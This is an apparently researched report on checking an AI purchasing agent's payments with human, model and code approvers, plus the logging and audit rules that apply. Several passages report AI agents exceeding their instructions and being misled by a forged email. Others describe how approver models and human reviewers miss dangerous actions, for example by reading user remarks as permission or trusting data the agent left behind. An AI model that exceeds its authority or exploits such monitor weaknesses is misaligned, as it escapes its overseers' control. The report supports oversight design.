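At a correlation `r` of 0.5, more than five times as many wrong payments get through as the company would expect assuming independence. At a correlation of 1, the second approver catches no wrong payments that the first missed. An organisation chart doesn't show `r`, so someone has to measure it.

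### Separate authors, same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment. Without communicating with each other, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on one million random inputs and found that several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault, mostly in difficult geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

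The students were formally independent, but they worked from the same specification and found the same parts difficult. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several vendors. On 429 inputs, two or more of the agents' 48 programs failed together, compared with about 115 inputs expected by chance. Many of these failures came from ambiguous or especially difficult parts of the specification.

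Maya's company could therefore make a simple improvement to its instructions for approvers. If they say "check that the bank details match our records", an approver may count an email in the company's inbox as a record. Naming the verified supplier list would prevent that misreading for every approver.

Correlated checks can still be useful. In the same experiment, a single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%.

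### The case for a second model

A second model can check every payment, including the thousands that Daniel will never see. The company also controls the model's input, and could include the order and the supplier list but leave out the forged email and the purchasing agent's explanation. Nothing in the input would then suggest that 7714 was correct. On this view, giving the second model a fresh context matters more than choosing one from a different manufacturer.

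Sion and April tested this with coding agents. Their framework rests on five principles:

- The builder's own tests never count as evidence by themselves ("no self-certification").
- The builder sees examples of its failures but not the verifier's tests, so it can't tailor its work to pass them.
- The verifier writes its first tests from the specification, before it sees the program.
- The verifier reports faults but doesn't repair them, since otherwise it becomes a second builder.
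- The final report lists what nobody verified, and a human decides whether to release the program.

In the study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, and wrote its own tests. Other copies of the same model, and GPT-5.5 from another provider, wrote tests independently. Sion and April measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected, over five runs per service. Each fault was a small change to a correct program that the basic tests did not detect.

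| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Tests that were themselves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context, with the program | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first and then the program | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| Other provider's model, specification first and then the program | 85.1% | 2.3% |

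The main comparison was between the builder and a fresh verifier, which was the same model working in two phases. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder on one, and they tied on the other 34 (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple tests). Where the verifier did better, the builder had typically programmed a subtle rule correctly but had not tested it. For example, the builder's tests for the documents service did not detect a change that tied certain payment keys to a login session instead of to the user. The verifier also raised ambiguities in the specification that the builder had not mentioned.

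The other provider's model added no detection. It did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none.

False alarms were a bigger problem than the last column suggests, because one bad test can block a release. Every final program was correct, yet a gate that required all tests to pass would have blocked the two-phase verifier's program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of these blocks came from a defect in the researchers' software, which counted tests it couldn't run as failures. Once those tests could run, the gate still blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, but none of those that the other provider's model had checked. The builder's own tests didn't block any correct programs.

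This is good evidence that a fresh context makes checking more thorough. It is much weaker evidence about shared mistakes, because the builder never delivered a faulty program. People use a second provider in the hope that its model won't repeat the first one's misreadings, and here there were none to repeat. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the second may also just have been a weaker tester. On the equipment service, the builder's tests did as well as the same-model verifier's. All three services were far smaller than most commercial software.

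#### Errors that different models share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured shared mistakes directly in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts both from their text and from their internal activity. With one way of reading the internal activity, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, the share was slightly lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

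The formula shows why diversity helped so little. With two miss rates of 10%, reducing `r` from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping `r` at 0.36 but using a second model that misses 5% lowers it to 2.9%. A company choosing a second model should therefore look first for an accurate one, and then for one from a different maker. Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge fixed claims.

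Adding more models has limited value too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

```
9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2
```

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

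Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models also tend to favour their own writing when they act as judges. A payment order contains little writing, so this bias probably matters more if the approver also reads the purchasing agent's justification, which is another reason to withhold the justification.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is smaller than another and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers this way. The method misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how two approvers would behave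 if both believed the forged email.

#### A model that approves in the user's place

Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, already relies on this kind of approver. It used to ask its user before running commands or changing files, but in "auto mode" a second model examines the riskier actions and allows or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and most malicious documents never reach the approver. In tests, the approver did worse when it could see the omitted text.

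The approver blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a significantly higher miss rate for deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because auto mode didn't check some file edits.

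In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user said as permission. A payment approver could make the same mistake with Maya's "please pay this invoice", which authorises a payment to the supplier but not to whatever account the agent finds.

### The case for fixed code

A program that compares the account number in the order with the one on the supplier list will reject 7714 every time. It doesn't tire, and it never reads the email. It also shares no training data with the purchasing agent, so when it misses a bad order, the cause is likely to be different, such as an outdated list.

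But code can check compliance with only some rules. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two timestamps to check whether the disclosure was on time, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is material. At Maya's company, code can check whether a payment exceeds €10,000, but not whether the price is reasonable.

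A company with a dozen payment rules can work out by hand which ones code can check and which need judgement, but a bank whose agents must follow thousands of regulations might want a model to do it. Rhodes tested whether models can, by having four models from three companies label 832 conditions. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On conditions from the EU's AI Act and a US financial regulator's guidance, agreement between pairs of models fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some models labelled too many of these conditions as checkable by code, and others too few.

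On the rules of a working credit agent, all four erred in the same direction, wrongly classifying between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as ones code could settle. This is the more dangerous error, because the system then applies a crude check without referring the question to anyone. For example, the agent itself fills in the field `customer_consent_logged`, so although a rule about that field looks like a simple lookup, the lookup only confirms that the agent recorded having consent.

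Asking several models didn't solve the problem. When all four agreed that code could check one of the credit agent's conditions, they were right in only 83% of cases, compared with 97% for the regulatory texts. Rhodes then tested the checks themselves, and accepted a check only if it read fields the agent couldn't write, responded when those fields' values changed and still worked after the record was reworded. This method accepted 20 conditions instead of 41 and was right about 85% of them, which is hardly an improvement.

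The credit agent had only 73 conditions, and the four models are fairly old. But a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, wrongly assigning 92% of the credit agent's judgement conditions to code. For now, people should decide which rules to assign to code.

#### Models gather the evidence and code gives the verdict

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, divide the work differently. Models decide what to check and collect the evidence, but only ordinary code can declare that a result has passed. Applied to the invoice, the process would go roughly like this:

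1. One model lists the requirements from the task alone, such as "the account belongs to the supplier", without seeing the purchasing agent's account of its work.
2. A second model looks for gaps in the list and for requirements that are too strict.
3. A third proposes how to check each requirement, a fourth runs the check, and a fifth reviews the evidence.
4. Code combines the results. A conclusive failure of a required check refutes the payment. A check that crashes leaves it unverified, and the agent's own record is never enough for a pass.

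(A sixth model breaks the agent's reasoning into separate claims.) An investigator can rerun the checks and see which one decided the outcome, which isn't possible when a model only gives a payment a score of 0.52.

The researchers tested the system on 89 computing tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. It picked a successful attempt for 80 tasks, while a scoring method that used the same model did so for 74. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed. In other tests, an agent that received the verifier's objections while it was still working solved 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37.

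The verifier also caught an error in a program that had passed its official tests. The program was supposed to compute a property of a matrix quickly and accurately, but the tests used only well-behaved matrices. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found one that produced a wrong answer and saved it so that anyone could repeat the test.

Models still choose which checks to run, and they can choose badly. In two of the six tasks where the system failed to pick a successful attempt, it had verified a faulty result by comparing it with data the agent itself had left behind. A supplier list that the purchasing agent can edit would mislead the verifier in the same way. The process also made the working agent take about ten times as long. That delay may be acceptable for an €18,400 payment, but not for every lookup.

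### The case for a human decision

Daniel can notice something that no rule covers, such as a supplier's unusually pushy tone, and phone someone the company has known for years. He can also refuse a payment that satisfies every check but makes no business sense. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives similar evidence from programming, where maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. (They didn't accept every reference solution either, so human judgement varies too.)

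People may also make more varied mistakes than AI models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the same holds for payments, an attentive person would give a more useful second opinion than another model would.

#### Approval out of habit

The weak point of human review seems to be attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

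Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's counts also imply that the testers' mistakes were almost independent of the model's, with a correlation of about 0.09. Of the 1,053 commands, both approvers caught 137, auto mode alone caught 800, the testers alone caught six, and both missed 110. But the testers caught so few that requiring both approvals would have reduced the misses only from 116, with auto mode alone, to 110.

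Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison. The testers worked in a study environment where a dangerous command could not harm anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than Daniel would be with his employer's money. The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so an approver who refused everything would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands each side blocked.

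Many users were already avoiding the requests. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. Auto mode is clearly better than no checks. Since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, though users can change it. It returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode, Auto-review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

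One of Anthropic's figures is more encouraging for human review. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, but they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. Daniel might do better with one question about whether this supplier has changed banks than with 40 requests to open files and look up records.

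#### More work than reviewers can read

Even attentive reviewers run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed code changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

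| Share of code changes with... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company's target may have contributed, because it counted merged changes, and a reviewer who objects delays a colleague's change from being counted. In the terms of IEEE 1012, that would weaken the independence of incentives, although He and colleagues did not test whether the target affected reviews.

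The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this is only weak evidence that the lost reviews had not been catching much. He and colleagues point out that counting reversals misses faults nobody has noticed and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

Open-source projects seem to have kept more of their human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects on GitHub and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, a share that stayed roughly constant. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but the gap disappeared when the analysis controlled for who contributed them.

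A human approval can also rest on an AI's judgement. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review. If Daniel asks an assistant whether the invoice looks right and clicks Approve when it says yes, the log records a human decision, but a model did most of the checking. The company could ask him to record his own answer before he sees the assistant's.

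### Choosing the check to suit the action

The evidence best fits the view that no single approver should decide everything. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) arranges checks in five levels: exact tests, written rules, delayed results from the real world, a model's judgement and a human's approval. Macedo mainly warns against treating a model's opinion as an exact test. Of 50 published procedures for running coding agents unattended, 35 relied mainly on exact tests or rules, 11 on a model's judgement and only one on a person.

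A single payment can need several of these levels. Code can check the account against the supplier list and the amount against the limit. A second model can read the invoice and the correspondence, and flag a new account or an odd request. Daniel then decides the few cases where the account isn't on the list, and phones the supplier on a number already on file. With 30 such cases a month, he has a fair chance of staying alert, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study became careless after 50 requests in one session.

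Something still has to decide which check each action gets. If a model decides, Rhodes's results suggest that it will send too many difficult cases to simple code. The company can avoid this by fixing the categories in advance and sending any action that fits none of them to a person. This will be annoying at first, but each new category means one less kind of action to ask a person about.

The second model can also miss bad payments, and Daniel won't see them if he reviews only the ones it flags. Sending him a small random sample of unflagged payments would show how often the model misses one and give him a reason to keep reading carefully.

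### A fair test of human, model and mixed approvers

None of the studies above settles which approver is best. Sion and April had no faulty programs from the builder, Anthropic did not count the harmless commands its testers refused, and He and colleagues observed a company without assigning reviewers at random. A fair experiment would have real finance staff approve payments as part of their ordinary work, with the same payments going to each kind of approver:

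- a person working alone
- a second model with a fresh context
- fixed rules that the company wrote beforehand
- a person who sees the model's recommendation first
- a person who decides first and then sees the model's recommendation
- code and a model for routine payments, with a person for the cases they flag

Everyone would have access to the same supplier list, and the researchers would assign staff to the human groups at random. The wrong payments should include mistakes that purchasing agents have made in real use, because planted ones may be unusually easy or hard for a particular model. The test would use practice accounts so that no money is lost. The researchers would count missed errors and wrongly refused payments, measure time and cost, and calculate `r` for each pair of approvers, including the purchasing agent and whoever checks it.

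The experiment would need about 240 wrong payments in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 5.5%. If one payment in 100 is wrong, each group would need 24,000 payments, which would take 2,000 hours to review at five minutes each. Fifty people could review one group's payments in a week, but more would be needed to account for differences between individuals.

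If every fifth payment were wrong, the approvers would soon notice and check harder than they do at work. The test would be cheaper, but it would make the human groups look better than they are, since the main doubt about human approvers is whether they still read the hundredth request after 99 harmless ones.

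## What evidence regulators and auditors accept

Even if Maya's employer found out which approver misses the fewest wrong payments, its auditor could reject that approver. Auditors work to written standards, most of which are older than AI agents and assume the approver is a person.

The documents also differ in how binding they are. A law binds everyone it covers. A control catalogue lists safeguards to choose from, and binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it. Guidance, such as the six agencies' advice on containment or NIST's concept paper on agent identity, binds nobody, although a company that ignored it might struggle to explain that after an accident. The text of the EU's AI Act doesn't require cryptographic logs, although it is the usual example given when people claim that the law already does. That common claim tends to blur the differences between laws, catalogues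 and guidance.

### Who the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices and lifts, in which AI may have a safety role. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Providers based elsewhere have the same duties if they sell in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

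Paying suppliers isn't on the Annex III list, so these rules probably don't apply to the purchasing agent, however much money it handles. They would apply to an agent that ranks job applicants for the same company.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the rules by 16 months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. It gives late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as the reasons. Under the regulation, the rules will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

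A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption may be hard to apply to agents, because companies often replace the underlying model and it isn't obvious when a new model counts as a significant design change.

### What the Act requires

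The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must include events that help people recognise when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and monitor it after sale and in use. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent has to work out which events to log for these purposes.

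Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same requirement for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, may change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. A company that kept logs for only six months could delete the log of a 4 March hiring decision in early September, four months before an annual audit begins.

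The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Deployers must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements don't mean that a person must approve every action, so a hiring agent could sort applications all day while a competent person monitored it and could intervene.

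The Act comes closest to separation of duties in its rule for remote biometric identification, which requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule has an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where the law classes the requirement as disproportionate.

### Whether the Act requires cryptographic logs

None of these four articles mentions hashes, digital signatures or checkpoints. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use or output, with measures that suit the risk, and that could be a good reason to sign some logs. But the main reason to store checkpoints elsewhere is that the operator may be dishonest, and a company that rewrites its own log isn't an unauthorised outsider.

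The Spanish AI supervisor's guide to record-keeping supports the narrower reading. AESIA (2025) asks companies to protect records against unauthorised access, unwanted changes and loss, and suggests access controls and redundant servers. It does not ask for hash chains or signed log entries, though it leaves security details to a separate guide. It mentions signatures once, in connection with the Act's Annex IV, which calls for test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Those reports document the provider's testing of the system, not what the system did afterwards.

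AESIA's guide isn't binding, but some of its suggestions would help an auditor of agents. Its list of typical log fields includes the user's identity, the model's version and settings, and the source of the input. It suggests that someone who doesn't develop or administer the system could be in charge of capturing records. It also says that a company must not destroy records involved in a legal process until someone authorises it.

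Technical standards could add more detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard also known as prEN 18229-1, includes a clause on protecting logs. But according to its table of contents, the clauses on implementation, storage and protection fit on one page, so they are unlikely to specify a cryptographic design in much detail. AESIA's guide lists the standard under an earlier title that also covered transparency and human oversight, but the May draft covers only logging.

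The draft relies on the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 for general rules on AI logs. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the international standard as a final draft in September. Earlier in the year, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave the European version's publication date as 14 June 2027, less than six months before the rules for Annex III systems take effect.

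If the EU formally recognises a finished standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's matching requirements. The company may still comply in another way, so even if a standard called for hash chains, using them would be an easy way to comply but not legally required.

### The NIST control catalogue

Special Publication 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies have to use it for most of their systems, and other organisations may adopt it or accept it in a contract. Agencies start from a low, moderate or high baseline, depending on how much harm a failure could do, and then adjust the selection. These controls matter most for the purchasing agent:

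| Control | What it requires | In the invoice case | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Decide which duties different individuals must perform, and set access rights to match | Maya can request the payment but not approve it | Moderate and high |
| AU-3, record content | Record the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identities involved | "Purchasing agent, for Maya, created a payment at 14:02, accepted" | All |
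| AU-6, review | Review the records at set intervals for unusual activity, and report it | Someone asks about a large payment to a new account | All |
| AU-9, protection | Protect records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion | The agent and its engineers can't edit the log | All |
| AU-9(3), cryptographic protection | Use cryptography to protect the records' integrity | The recorder signs or chains its entries | High only |
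| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provide irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, took a specified action | The payment order has a signature tied to the agent | High only |

The catalogue includes cryptographic protection of logs, but an agency with a moderate-impact system can omit it. AU-3 doesn't require logs to record the sum or the account number, which is the same gap Zhao found in the IETF's minimum list. In its explanation of AC-5, NIST also warns against letting the same staff administer both access controls and audit functions. At Maya's company, this means the engineer who sets the agent's permissions shouldn't run the agent's log.

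NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. It has not yet published one for agents. As of 20 October, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed overlays for single agents and groups of agents only as proposed use cases. In its January outline, NIST (2026) put the volume on agents last of five and planned to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed.

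That outline covers predictive AI, such as a program that forecasts when a machine will fail. It proposes event logging and AU-6, but not AC-5. This is weak guidance for agents, because the list is incomplete and a forecasting program doesn't make payments. The outline also assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline, which includes AC-5 but neither of the controls marked "high only". If the agent overlay makes the same assumption, it will have to add cryptographic protection explicitly.

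### Securities records and company accounts

US securities law is stricter about altered records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to preserve many records for three or six years. Since 2023, its Rule 17a-4 has let brokers that keep these records electronically either use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, from which they can recreate the original. A broker that chooses the audit trail must also preserve "signatures" and other data that show a record is authentic. Of these laws, this rule comes closest to requiring a tamper-evident log, but a broker can comply without a hash chain or an outside witness.

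A companion rule lists what a record of a customer's order must contain, including who entered or accepted the order on the customer's behalf. The rule is written as if this were always a person. A broker whose AI agent enters orders would be wise to record both the agent and the person who authorized it.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC, addressed agents in December 2025, in a new section on generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the section describes keeping logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model a firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA sees a risk that agents may act without human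 sign-off, exceed their authority or be hard to audit.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report creates no new rules, but it indicates what examiners may ask about. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) describes the report as a material change in firms' duties once an AI system can act as well as write. Logs of prompts and outputs suit a chatbot better than an agent, because they might contain the purchasing agent's message "I've paid the invoice" but not the order it sent to the payment service.

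If Maya's employer is listed on a US stock exchange, accounting rules also require its books to reflect its transactions accurately in reasonable detail. Its controls must give reasonable assurance that every transaction has management's "general or specific authorization". A standing permission to pay known suppliers up to €10,000 could be general authorization, and Daniel's approval of one order is specific authorization. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess these controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must too. The act also sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation, but it doesn't prescribe how a company should build its logs.

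### Who answers for the payment

An agent isn't a legal person and can't owe the supplier €18,400. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on the chatbot's wrong description of bereavement fares. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to let a company blame its software.

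Companies can also bind themselves through software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A party can prove in any manner that an electronic record is attributable to a company, for instance by showing that a security procedure worked. Signed receipts and delegated tokens are therefore useful evidence, but a court can also consider emails, testimony or ordinary logs.

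Liability for the diverted payment depends largely on whether the company authorised it. If the company denies this, EU payment law requires the payment service to prove that it authenticated the order and recorded it accurately. The service's record that somebody used the right credential may not be enough on its own. Business customers can waive these protections by contract. If the company did authorise the payment and its own agent supplied the wrong account number, the service has generally executed the order correctly by paying that account. It must help to recover the money, but the company is likely to bear the loss and still owe the supplier.

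Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer and warn the payer of a mismatch. A record that the agent went ahead despite such a warning would badly weaken the company's position. Whether the company could then recover anything from the agent's vendor would depend largely on their contract.

### How an auditor tests the approval rule

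Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a second person approved every payment above €10,000 last year. Under AS 2201, the US standard for audits of internal control, the auditor first tests the control's design, which means checking whether the rule would prevent wrong payments if everyone followed it. The auditor might follow one payment from request to bank transfer, talk to Daniel and inspect the gate's settings.

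The company's original rule would probably fail this test. It let a manager approve "supplier invoice, €18,400" without an account number, and two payments of €9,200 would have needed no approval. Recording every approval properly would not fix these design flaws.

Suppose the company has since corrected the rule. The auditor then tests whether the rule operated all year, and needs a complete list of the payments it should have covered. The company supplies a list of 360. If that list came from a search for the purchasing agent's name, it omits payments from the older invoicing script. The auditor therefore examines the search and compares the list with statements obtained directly from the bank. If the statements show 372 payments above €10,000, the auditor looks at the 12 missing ones first, because no sample from the company's list could include them.

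Auditors commonly check a sample of about 25 instances when a control operates many times a day, and they might use a similar number here. If 36 of the 360 approvals were defective, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 7% of the time. If four were defective, it would miss all four about 75% of the time. The auditor would have to check about 190 approvals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four.

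With structured records, a program can check all 360 for a valid approver, a matching hash and an approval that came before the payment. The auditor can then use the sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether Daniel had really looked at the supplier list, which clicking Approve doesn't prove. Similarly, under FINRA's rules, brokers who review staff correspondence can't count merely opening a message as a review.

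Under AS 2201, asking Daniel whether he checks the account numbers produces the weakest evidence. Stronger evidence comes, in increasing order, from watching him do it, inspecting the records he left and repeating the check. To repeat it for the payment of 4 March, the auditor needs the order as Daniel saw it and the supplier list as it stood that day. A company that keeps only the current list can't provide the March version, which might have included a fraudster's account that was gone by April.

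A single exception contradicts a claim in Zhao's scheme, but it doesn't always mean that a control failed. AS 2201 allows an auditor to find a control effective despite an occasional deviation, because no control gives absolute assurance. The auditor still has to find out why the deviation happened. If Daniel forgot one payment during a busy week, the year's other payments may be fine, but they are all in doubt if the gate accepts the agent's own approvals.

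The auditor also has to consider how large an error the same flaw could have let through, not only the one that occurred. The diverted invoice would make the accounts wrong by €18,400, because the books would show the supplier as paid when the company still owes the money. That is too little to matter in a large company's accounts, but a flaw that would also have let through €2 million is serious even if nobody has diverted that much.

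### The evidence file for the €18,400 payment

For a single disputed payment, the company can assemble a file that an outsider could check. Most of the records in it should come from sources other than the agent.

| Question | Record | Producer | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Token and key used for the order | Payment service | Match the key to the company's register of agents on 4 March | The credential belongs to a shared account such as finance-ops |
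| For whom? | Maya's request and the delegation chain | Maya's application and the authorization server | Follow the task's identifier from her request to the order | The chain has a gap, or Maya made no such request |
| With what authority? | Permissions and payment policy in force at 14:02 | Authorization server and policy store | Reconstruct them from the dated history of changes | The permission had expired, or someone changed the policy afterwards |
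| Who approved exactly this payment? | Approval with a hash of the order | Approval system that the agent can't write to | Recompute the hash, and check the approver's role and controller | The only approval is the agent's own, or it covers a different order |
| Was it the supplier's account? | Supplier list as of 4 March, and the source of the number in the order | Staff who maintain the list, and the recorder | Compare the two, and phone the supplier on a number already on file | The number appears only in an email |
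| What happened? | Bank statement and payment confirmation | Bank and payment service | Obtain both directly and compare sum, account and time | They differ from each other or from the order |
| Is any payment missing? | All payments for March | Company and bank | Match the two lists in both directions | A payment appears on one side only |
| Has anyone changed the log? | The 14:15 checkpoint | Outside accountant | Check the log against it | The log doesn't match, or nobody lodged a checkpoint |

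A company can't test its payment service's internal systems. Payment services often hire their own auditors to report on their controls, and the company's auditor can usually rely on such a report after checking that it covers the systems the company uses and the months being audited.

For the payment as it originally happened, the file would clearly show where the money went and when. It would not prove that the payment was approved, because the agent wrote the only entry recording approval, or that the account number was correct, because the number came from the forged email.

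### Whether an automated approver is enough

Auditors have long accepted some automatic approvals. Many accounting systems approve an invoice without human review if it matches the purchase order and the delivery record. AS 2201 generally treats an automated control as less risky than a manual one if the company controls changes to its software. The auditor may need to test only a few cases, because the program handles matching invoices in the same way. This approach also suits code that compares an account number with the supplier list.

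A model that reads invoices and correspondence may judge the same invoice differently on a second run, and its provider may replace it during the year. It would make more sense to test the model as auditors test a human approver than as a conventional automated control, with samples from the whole year and from each version of the model. But under AS 2201, auditors also determine whether "the person performing the control" has the necessary authority and competence. The company can measure a model's competence by counting its mistakes, but it is much less clear whether a model can have authority of its own.

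Authorities use different words for who must do the checking:

| Rule | Who must check | Could a model do it alone? | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Natural persons | No, for oversight of high-risk systems | The text is already clear, though a standard could define effective oversight |
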